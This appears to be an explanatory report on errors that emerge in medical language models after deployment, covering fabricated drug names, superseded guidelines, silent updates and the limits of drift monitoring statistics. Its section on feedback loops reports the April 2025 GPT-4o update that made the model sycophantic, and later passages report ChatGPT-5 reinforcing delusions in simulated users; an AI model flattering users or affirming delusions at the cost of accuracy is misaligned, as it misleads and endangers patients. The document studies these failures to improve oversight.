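# New Errors in Medical Language Models After Deployment: Fabricated Drug Names, Outdated Guidance and Feedback Loops

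## What can go newly wrong with a medical language model after it is deployed?

A medical language model is a program that reads and writes text for health care. It may be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that people ask about their health, or a product that a company has built on such a model for hospitals and clinics. Developers test these systems before release, and a careful hospital tests them again before switching them on, but people discover some kinds of error only when the system is in use. Each such kind is a new failure mode, where "new" refers to when people first saw the error, which may be much older.

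*What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that some models, when given made-up drug names, answered as though the drugs were real. Two annotators checked 70 of those answers. More than three quarters contained facts about real medicines, commonly because the model had treated the made-up name as a brand name or alias of one.

Guidance goes out of date. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, asked 28 models about a recently changed Australian vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 answered wrongly, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. When the prompt included the current clause, all 28 answered correctly.

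The third example is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data, ratings or behaviour that shape its later outputs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and trying to please them at the cost of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the shift to a new training signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour an agreeable answer. OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. ChatGPT is not a medical product, but *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* points to the danger of asking medical questions of a model that goes along with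 whatever the user suggests.

### How the models produce text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "the usual starting dose of metformin is", the token for 500 gets a high probability because the sentence usually continues that way. The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the predictions match a vast body of text.

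Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this procedure produces flexible, fluent writing but guarantees neither factual consistency nor valid logic. It doesn't include checking a register of licensed medicines. When the likely continuation is false, the model produces a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no support in the source or in medical evidence. The software also usually chooses among continuations with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers in a row, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has changed.

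A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. This knowledge becomes sparse at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as current guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Retrieval does not change the weights. Epstein's test with the clause pasted in was a best case for retrieval, since the passage was always the right one.

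Medical products rely on these sources to different degrees. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, so some of its errors start with the speech input. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a drug against stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. The scribe garbled the name of a real drug, which is a different error from inventing a drug. Other tools summarize a patient's chart. Evidence-search tools retrieve papers and guidelines and write an answer from them, and decision-support tools suggest a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. Patient chatbots answer the public directly, sometimes with a web search and sometimes from parametric knowledge alone. Doctors may not know which model their software runs on, because in Epstein's experience as a general practitioner, practices are rarely told.

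### Where a new failure mode comes from

Suppose a hospital's evidence tool recommends a wrong dose, and nobody has seen it do so before.

An error found after deployment may have been present at launch. No test set covers every question, and few people would think to include one about a drug that does not exist. Rerunning the launch version on the same question can confirm that the error was already there, if it fails in the same way.

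Alternatively, a change to the model or to something around it introduced the error. In that case, the launch version answers correctly where the current version fails, and restoring the old parts one at a time shows which change caused it.

Using the model can also create errors. A wrong statement in an AI-written note may stay in the patient's chart until the next summary repeats it. The version history won't explain the error, because nobody changed the product. Running the same model on the same patient, with and without the earlier output in its input, can show whether that output caused the error.

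Real cases mix these origins. In the GPT-4o episode, the ratings came from people using the model but reached it through a training update, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI's early assessment is that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. It remains unclear how much the ratings contributed on their own.

Wrong answers that look the same can have different causes, which need different repairs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a classification of AI failures that monitoring does not catch, gives three such causes: nobody built a check on a high-stakes output, a document index went stale, or the provider changed the model without announcing it. Rolling back the model, for example, does not fix a stale index.

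All of these comparisons require access to the launch version, which an organisation that rents a model from a provider cannot count on. They also require repeated sampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a null test that should come first, which samples one unchanged model twice and measures the difference between the two sets of answers. Only a larger difference between versions is evidence of change.

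Repeated runs of the same model can differ a little or a lot. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 276 of 284 results agreed. Older models were much less consistent. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question practice exam in radiation and cancer biology five times. Its total score stayed between 60% and 62% even though 21% to 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next, so a stable score is weak evidence that the answers are stable.

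### What changes while the product keeps its name

The most direct change is to the model itself. Providers replace or retrain models, sometimes under the same name, and a silent update is one that the organisation using the product does not hear about. (OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.)

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, partly because the June version no longer worked through the steps when the prompt asked it to. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all the exam questions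 must therefore have gone from right to wrong, with any beyond 4.2% offset by questions that went from wrong to right. The paper doesn't report how much the exam answers vary when the same version is run twice. On an opinion survey, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June one, so chance could account for a fair part of the 12.2%.

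GPT-4 got slightly worse on that exam, but an update can also make some answers wrong while average accuracy improves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. They studied five updates within families of small open models, and each update raised average accuracy. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of these. The benchmarks were general and the models far smaller than those behind current medical products, so these rates do not apply to medical products, but updates to those products probably cause negative flips too. This is the reason for regression tests, in which someone reruns a fixed set of questions after every change to see which answers have become wrong.

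The recent evidence on medical questions is patchier. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that releases of Claude 3.5 from different months of 2024 performed differently. In Epstein's test of Australian rules, with no sources supplied, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.0%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Terra's 77.2%. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4%, below Qwen 3.7 Max's 64.7%. The two Qwen models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drop may be due to chance, but it is reason enough not to assume that the newer version is safer on local rules.

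Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a more drastic change in a model whose name stayed the same. They ran simulated conversations with users who showed signs of mania, psychosis or conspiratorial thinking, and compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with those an earlier benchmark had obtained in August through the same programming interface. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outnumbered helpful ones such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about the same ratio. Results for GPT-4o, which both projects also tested, barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in test set-up is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT-5's technical name ended in "latest", a label that a provider can assign to any version.

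A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights, because the operator can edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation and hidden from the user. OpenAI's first repair in April 2025 was a new system prompt, released on a Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy before the full rollback began on the Monday. A new system prompt can presumably make a model's behaviour worse just as quickly.

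Tests may also miss what users get because of the layers around a model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred simulated users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as it did through the programming interface, which most researchers use for testing. OpenAI's documentation presents the two as counterparts.

Changing a setting to save money can affect a medical model's safety. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions designed to reveal unsafe tendencies. With step-by-step reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. When reasoning was turned off, the same models' answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a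 hospital that tested the product with reasoning on has then tested a different configuration from the one in use.

Errors can also come from the documents and tools that the model relies on. The retrieval index, the searchable store of documents, can cause errors if someone loads a draft or a foreign guideline, or if it isn't updated when guideline bodies issue new editions. Connected tools such as dose calculators, interaction databases and links to the patient record can also introduce errors. If a laboratory link starts to send a value in a different unit, the model can reason correctly and still recommend the wrong dose. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI-generated dietary advice, lists changes that call for repeating the affected tests, including changes to the model, prompt, retrieval collection, clinical guidance, safety rules, workflow and patient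 population.

Users and their questions also change. A tool that a hospital tested on specialists' questions spreads to junior doctors, staff on other wards or patients, who use different words and leave out details that specialists would include. The error rate can then rise even though the software has not changed. Strictly speaking, most of these errors were already hidden at launch, because the model would have failed on the same questions then if anyone had asked them.

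Finally, medicine changes. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 revisions of individual recommendations from successive editions of clinical guidelines. Of these, 541 were additions and 152 changed a dose or schedule.

One revision in Epstein's test shows what this means for a model. After an attack of acute rheumatic fever, a young patient takes long-term antibiotics to prevent another. For a teenager without heart disease, a 2017 review gave the minimum as ten years or until age 21. In 2020 the Australian guideline changed this to five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. A model with frozen weights that answered "ten years" in 2019 would still answer "ten years" today, but that answer would have gone from defensible to wrong. Drift monitoring, which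 statistically compares a system's current inputs or outputs with those of an earlier period, would find no change in the answer. Freezing a model protects a hospital from silent updates to it, but some of the model's answers will eventually become outdated in this way.

Tests go out of date in the same way. Epstein's own answer key relied on the 2017 review until a correction in October 2026. Because of this, it had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule and credited 8 for giving the old one.

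### Twelve thyroid cases, eleven months apart

In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave 12 cases to the public chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 23 April 2024 and again, with the same prompt, on 23 March 2025. The cases concerned thyroid nodules with an unclear biopsy and thyroid cancers of low or low-to-intermediate risk, where doctors disagree about what to do. In one, a 60-year-old woman has a 7 mm tumour, and the options are to watch it, destroy it with heat, or remove half or all of the thyroid.

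Gemini changed its answer in 7 of the 12 cases, Copilot in 5 and ChatGPT in 4. The number of answers matching the American and European guidelines rose slightly, from 8 to 10 each for ChatGPT and Copilot and from 5 to 6 for Gemini. Some answers moved towards the guidelines, others moved away, and some changed from one poor option to another. The exact split is uncertain because the paper reports three moves towards the guidelines and two away for both ChatGPT and Copilot, which would give each a total of 9, not 10.

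The study reports only one run per date, so it can't show whether these changes came from updates or chance. Chance may well explain ChatGPT's changes, which occurred in four of the twelve cases, or 33%. The paper identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which changed between 21% and 33% of its answers from one attempt at the cancer biology exam to the next. The comparison is rough because the exam questions were of a different kind. Gemini's seven changes are harder to attribute to chance, since the paper lists two models for it, Gemini 1.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

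Some inconsistency persists in later versions. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked ChatGPT the same 16 patient questions twice in late 2025, four days apart, and 2 of the 16 answers received a different accuracy rating the second time. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends putting high-risk questions to each model at least three to five times, ideally on different dates and after major updates, to distinguish a stable tendency from a one-off error. A hospital needs to know the cause of such variation when deciding whether to complain to its supplier, but the cause makes no difference to a patient who asks once, because the advice depends on the day either way.

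The guidelines for judging the answers have also changed. Effraimidis and colleagues marked both rounds against guidelines from 2015, 2022 and 2023. The American Thyroid Association has since published its 2025 guidelines, so an answer marked correct in March 2025 may need marking again.

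## Why does statistical drift monitoring miss these errors?

Statistical drift monitoring misses superseded guidance and fabricated drug names mainly because it does not check whether answers are right. Instead, software tracks measures such as how long the answers are, how often the model refuses and which departments send the questions. It raises an alarm when these measures move too far from their values in a reference period, such as the weeks when the hospital tested the tool and found it good enough. This costs less than having clinicians check every answer, which a hospital cannot afford.

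### What the monitors compute

Much of the method comes from banking. A bank that lends on the advice of a statistical model may have to wait twelve months to learn which borrowers default. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks check whether this month's applicants still resemble the ones on whom they built the model. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the values of some variable into bins and compares each bin's current share, p, with its share in the reference period, q:

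PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. A bin adds nothing if its share has stayed the same and a positive amount if it has grown or shrunk. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers used to be short, 50% medium and 20% long, and that the shares are now 20%, 50% and 30%. The short and long bins each add about 0.04, so the PSI is 0.08. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. A tenth of all answers have gone from short to long, and the monitor stays silent. (*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper level at 0.2.)

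These levels are rules of thumb. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that analysts use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and misses. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) adds that following them means replacing models too often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large. For example, under the standard chi-square approximation, with ten bins and 200 answers in each period, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time.

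Monitors commonly use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test for quantities on a continuous scale, such as response time. For every possible value, the test compares the share of observations at or below that value in each period, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The test accounts for sample size, but with large samples it can flag very small changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would call that a change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, describes KS tests and PSI as the standard tools of industrial monitoring for language models.

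Neither statistic accounts for what a text means. To get closer to meaning, engineers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The angle between two lists measures the distance between their texts. To compare whole periods, a monitor can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which adds the average similarity among old texts to the average among new texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new texts. The result is close to zero if both periods have the same mix of texts.

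### When the right answer changes and the traffic does not

Let X be a question, including the patient's details, and Y the right answer. Statisticians split their joint distribution into two parts, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each question arrives, and P(Y|X) describes which answer is right for a given question. An ageing population changes P(X) because more questions concern old people. A revised guideline changes P(Y|X) because the same patient should now get a different treatment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, gives updated guidelines as its example of a change in P(Y|X).

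A label is a correct answer attached to a case. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a monitor without labels can detect a change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, but cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone.

A monitor for a language model usually has access to the model's answers as well as the questions, but the answers don't help if the model's weights and settings are frozen. Such a model answers a given question with the same probabilities each time, so if the mix of questions stays the same, the mix of answers does too. PSI, KS and MMD then measure only chance variation.

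Suppose a tool gets twenty questions a month to which the Australian rheumatic fever rule applies, and always answers "ten years". When the minimum falls to five years, all twenty answers become wrong, but their length, vocabulary and embeddings stay the same. The probabilities that the model assigns to its words do not change either, so a monitor that tracks the model's confidence would also miss the change.

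Measures that sound more clinical have the same limit. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) suggests using PSI to compare diagnosis codes from one admission year to the next, as a light signal that can prompt a closer review. The PSI would change if a hospital began to admit more patients with heart failure, but not if the advice on heart failure became outdated.

Real traffic can give a monitor a little more information than this, because doctors start to mention a new drug in their questions when a guideline introduces it, and a monitor on the wording of questions might detect that. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also describes cases where right answers shift gradually and the data pass through intermediate stages, which a monitor can follow without labels. Guideline changes seldom have such stages, because the recommendation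 changes on the day of publication.

Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that an existing type of monitor could catch if someone installed it. By that distinction, a monitor that receives only questions and answers cannot detect superseded guidance. A check against a register of licensed medicines could detect a fabricated drug name, but general-purpose drift statistics do not include one.

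### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

Embeddings often fail to fill this gap, even though they represent what a text is about. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) suggests that this is because training places texts close together when they occur in similar contexts, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" therefore get similar embeddings as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Marín calls this explanation a working hypothesis. A benchmark of common misconceptions supports it, but nobody has proved it for embedding models in general.

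Errors about rules are especially hard to separate from correct answers. When Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory, one answer about a US retirement account invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax but used only the vocabulary of tax law. Medical guidelines are also rules, and replacing "five years" with "ten years" probably moves an embedding very little. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the same person described the repair of misfolded proteins, and the vocabulary from that other topic measurably shifted the answer's embedding. Marín counts invented institutions among the detectable errors, so some fabricated drug names may be detectable too. But a plausible name in an otherwise ordinary prescribing sentence changes only one word, so it may be harder to detect.

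*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector built on embeddings and related measures of similarity. The detector was set to catch about 95% of the false answers in several collections, and Sinha counted how many faithful answers it also flagged. In one collection, where the false answers were answers to other questions, it flagged no faithful ones. In another, which held errors that six language models had made while summarizing documents or answering from them, it flagged 88% of the faithful answers, far too many to be useful in practice.

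On a third collection, Sinha also tried GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another's output. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers and caught 67% of the false ones. At that lower catch rate, the embedding method would still have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. The text therefore contains information that helps separate false answers from faithful ones, but distances between embeddings don't capture it. Sinha expects the problem to grow as models write better, because their errors become more plausible.

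Sinha tested single answers, but the result also applies to drift monitors, which compare whole periods. If true and false answers occupy the same region, replacing some true answers with false ones barely changes the distribution.

### A rare error in numbers

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs contain a fabricated drug name and that an update raises this to 0.3%. A hospital that generates 10,000 outputs a month goes from about 10 bad ones to about 30. Suppose also, generously, that the monitor can recognize every fabricated name and computes a PSI on exactly that variable, with one bin for outputs that contain such a name and one for the rest:

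PSI = (0.003 − 0.001) × ln(0.003 / 0.001) + (0.997 − 0.999) × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.002

The usual alarm threshold for the PSI is 0.1. To reach it, fabricated names would have to appear in about 3% of outputs, thirty times the original rate. A monitor on answer length would be far less sensitive. Even if every additional bad output moved from one of ten equal-sized length bins to another, the PSI would be only 0.00008.

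Du Pisanie and colleagues point out an exception: the PSI becomes infinite when a category is present in one period and absent from the other. At a rate of 0.1%, a reference sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no fabricated name, and the first one to appear afterwards would then set off the alarm. Whether the monitor reacts to a tripling of the rate would therefore depend on whether the reference sample happened to include a fabricated name.

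A better threshold helps only up to a point. The threshold needed to separate real change from chance falls as samples grow, so enough data could justify an alarm at 0.002. But someone must first find the fabricated names, which means reading the outputs if there is no automatic check. If 0.1% of outputs contain a fabricated name, a reviewer must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, the chance of seeing none). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.3% at the 5% significance level, reviewers must read about 7,800 outputs from each period. At two minutes per output, reading both sets would take one person thirteen 40-hour weeks.

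| Error rate before and after | PSI on that variable | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of one case, at the earlier rate | Outputs to review in each period to tell the rates apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 0.02 | 300 | 770 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.002 | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% and 0.03% | 0.0002 | 30,000 | 78,000 |

If an error is ten times rarer, reviewers must read ten times as many randomly sampled outputs to find it. Only the largest users could realistically review enough of them to catch rare errors that could kill someone.

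### Does drift predict harm in a general model?

Even perfect drift measurement is useful only if drift is related to performance. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this relationship has weakened for language models.

Their argument starts with older medical AI, such as a model that predicts sepsis. Its developers train it for one task on records from a defined group of patients, and it always fits those patients better than others. Patients and outcomes change over the years, so its performance is bound to decline. In that setting, a shift in the inputs is a sensible early warning because it shows that new data are becoming less like the records used to train the model.

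Developers don't train a general language model on a hospital's patients or for its tasks, yet the model can summarize patients' visits and answer questions about them. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data, and hospitals often don't know what those data contain. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume such a model will degrade because the patients have changed. They expect its performance to vary with context, including the state of medical knowledge, the wording of prompts, the local culture and the software around the model. They also expect it to behave differently with different populations, but not necessarily in predictable ways. They propose monitoring capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarization, instead of individual tasks.

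This argument is conceptual and has no data behind it. One objection is that a monitor doesn't need the training data, since a hospital can use any period when the tool worked well as its reference. Guan and Zhou (2026) used a similar approach in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, and their result favours Kellogg and colleagues. They used a frozen model that matches microscope images to written descriptions to recognize tumours. Images from three hospitals were the reference, and the new data were images from two other hospitals, each with a different type of scanner.

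Both new hospitals differed from the reference by roughly 25 times the normal variation, as measured by MMD. The model's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. Another distance measure was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose. That hospital is a clear case of large drift without harm, but one model at two sites is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

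Guan and Zhou had more success tracking the model's confidence. At the hospital where performance collapsed, the model's estimated probabilities of a tumour clustered around 50%. Tracking confidence could help with unfamiliar inputs, but not with superseded guidance, which a frozen model repeats with the same confidence as before.

### What drift monitors do catch

Kellogg and colleagues would keep these statistics. Their list of automatic measures includes token count, cost, response time, and how often users accept or edit a draft. Such measures respond well to changes that affect a large share of outputs. If an update raises refusals from 2% to 10% of answers, the PSI on refusals is about 0.14, above the first alarm level. The measures would also detect a new system prompt that makes most answers much longer.

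Drift tests work best for detecting silent updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that records the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer and checks whether their distribution has changed. In trials on deliberately altered models, the test could detect a single step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. It also found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial access points. The test requires the provider to disclose these probabilities. A hospital whose provider does so could learn of a silent update soon after it happens, but someone would still have to find out whether the medical answers had become worse.

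Monitoring the questions is also useful. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports on a service with hundreds of millions of users, where privacy rules restrict access to what people write. The monitor uses structured descriptions of the queries, which the operators also use to generate artificial test queries. If a medical tool spreads from specialists to patients, such monitoring could show that the old test questions no longer resemble the real ones. The paper largely leaves the link between these descriptions and answer quality to future work.

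The best hospital evidence for monitoring without labels comes from a predictive model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build and monitor a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector picked up differences between academic and community hospitals and in where patients came from, as well as changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The changes in test ordering lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

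The same detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. It also found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, although it did detect one in April 2020 when the researchers used a rolling 14-day window. A long comparison period can dilute the effect of even a pandemic. The model being monitored also met the assumptions that Kellogg and colleagues describe, because it had one task and had learned it from these hospitals' own patients. The detector's successes are therefore weak evidence about language models.

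A hospital that monitors only a model's inputs or only its performance will miss some changes in the other. In tests on medical images, including chest X-rays from the start of the pandemic, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance alone was a poor indicator of whether the data had drifted.

### Monitoring with labelled samples

If the monitor lacks the right answers, a hospital can collect some. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) want this to become routine in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They use "statistically valid" to mean tests with explicit guarantees about their error rates, including false alarms and misses.

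The proposed method first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the hospital tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that it fixed in advance. The alarm requires evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance at launch and M₁ is performance now. A further test marks each prediction as right or wrong and checks how the right and wrong predictions are distributed across patients. It can reveal a group for whom the model has got worse even though average performance has stayed the same.

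Dolin and colleagues name new guidelines as a cause of changes in P(Y|X), and their test for such changes uses labels from the start. This is essential because new guidelines don't change the inputs, so a hospital that collected labels only after an alarm on its inputs would never check a superseded recommendation. Labels are expensive, so they also discuss ways to need fewer of them, such as choosing the most informative cases or using substitutes like billing codes.

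They say explicitly that the proposal covers only predictive models and not yet generative systems. The unsolved problems they list include hallucinations, outputs that vary from run to run, changes in prompts, and feedback loops. Regulation has a similar gap. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review of AI in diabetes treatment, notes that, to its authors' knowledge, neither the EU's AI Act nor its medical-device rules specify drift measures suited to free text.

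Labels are also harder to get for free text. When a model predicts death within two weeks, the correct label is known two weeks later. Written advice has to be judged answer by answer by a clinician who knows the current guideline. Otherwise the labels will be out of date, as some of Epstein's were.

Sample size remains a problem even with perfect labels. Suppose a changed recommendation concerns 1% of the questions a tool receives, and the tool now gets all of these wrong, raising its overall error rate from 5% to 6%. An 80% chance of detecting the rise would require about 8,200 randomly sampled, labelled answers from before the change and another 8,200 from after it. Someone who knew which recommendation had changed could find the error by asking the tool about it a few times.

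## How does a model come to name a drug that does not exist, or the wrong drug?

A wrong drug name can get into a model's output in four ways. The model may invent a name. It may accept a false name from the user and answer as though the medicine existed. It may confuse two similar drugs, either naming the wrong one or describing one with facts about the other. When the input is speech, the software may transcribe the name incorrectly before the language model receives the text. Checking names against a register of licensed medicines can catch an invented name but not a swapped one, because the swapped drug exists.

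Models can invent drug names because they write one likely token at a time and do not check the result against a list of real drugs. *What's in a Name?* gives an example from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which answered a question about the sleeping pill zolpidem and mentioned "Zolpimistine" as an extended-release version. The extended-release version is called Ambien CR, but the paper lists the answer as a correct description of the drug. There is also a zolpidem mouth spray called Zolpimist, so the model may have started with that name and added an ending to it.

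Multiple-choice exams can't show how often models invent drug names. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, gave five chatbots 480 questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam and told them to answer only with option letters, so they had no chance to invent a name. Researchers have learned more by giving models made-up drug names and recording the responses.

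### What the ending of a drug name gives away

The World Health Organization oversees the generic names of medicines and uses standard affixes, mostly endings, to show what kind of drug each one is. Ampicillin and amoxicillin share -cillin because both are penicillin antibiotics. Palbociclib and ribociclib share -ciclib, the ending for cancer drugs that block enzymes called cyclin-dependent kinases. The rest of the name, such as ampi- or palbo-, identifies the individual drug, and *What's in a Name?* calls it the stem.

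A pharmacist who sees an unfamiliar drug name ending in -cillin can guess that the drug is an antibiotic, and knows that this is a guess. A language model has learned from text in which -cillin usually appears near words about bacteria and infections. The ending alone therefore makes the model more likely to produce those words, even if it has never seen the whole name.

To isolate this effect, the researchers started from the American Medical Association's list of affixes and built three names for each. The first was a real drug, such as ampicillin. The second was a fake drug with the real affix and a made-up stem, such as dimicillin. The third was a nonsense word with a made-up stem and ending, such as dimiglimto. They searched Google for every fake name to check that no such medicine existed.

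They gave the names to ten models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to choose the drug's definition from four options: the definition that fits the affix, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open task, the model answered a patient's question, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection. An LLM judge then decided whether the answer treated the drug as real, and its decisions matched those of human annotators on 92% of 300 sampled answers.

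Fake drugs drew more acceptance than nonsense words in both tasks, so a real affix was enough to make models more likely to treat a name as a medicine. The paper's detailed results for three models, combined here across all 653 drugs, show how large the effect was:

| Model | Chose the affix's definition: real drugs | Fake drugs | Treated the drug as real in an open answer: real drugs | Fake drugs |
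|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

Meditron3 is a version of the same Qwen model with additional medical training. That training made it better at recognizing real drugs, but in open answers it accepted fake ones nearly twice as often. HuatuoGPT, another medical version of the same model, had a similar weakness and often accepted even nonsense words. A hospital can't assume that a model with medical training will be better at noticing a false name.

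In the multiple-choice task, the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and the Gemini models, relied on the affix more than the 7-billion-parameter models did, presumably because they have learned more affixes. The effect also appeared when the question had no clinical context ("What is dimicillin?") and when the researchers attached affixes to everyday words. Models described *tablecillin*, for example, as a plausible drug. Asking models to reason before answering generally made them more cautious about fake drugs, but they also rejected slightly more real ones.

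The paper's main text reports that few affixes have the same effect with nearly every made-up stem, but its appendix describes this consistency as widespread. In both, the strongest affixes include those of cancer drugs that inhibit a particular protein, such as PARP or EGFR.

### How much of a real drug's meaning comes from its affix?

A model that knows ampicillin and a model that merely recognizes -cillin can give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers changed parts of a real name and measured the probability that the model gave to the right definition (or, in the open task, to treating the drug as real). Call this probability P_real for the full name, P_affix when only the affix is real, P_stem when only the stem is real, and P_none when neither is. The three scores are:

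Affix score = (P_affix − P_none) / (P_real − P_none)

Stem score = (P_stem − P_none) / (P_real − P_none)

Whole-name score = (P_real − P_affix − P_stem + P_none) / (P_real − P_none)

The denominator is the total effect of using the real name instead of nonsense. The whole-name score is the share of that effect that appears only when the right stem and affix occur together. The three scores always add up to 1.

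Suppose the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.10. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, the stem score is 0.15 / 0.80 ≈ 0.19, and the whole-name score is 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.06. This model would identify the drug correctly 90% of the time, but three quarters of its apparent knowledge of the drug would come from the name's ending.

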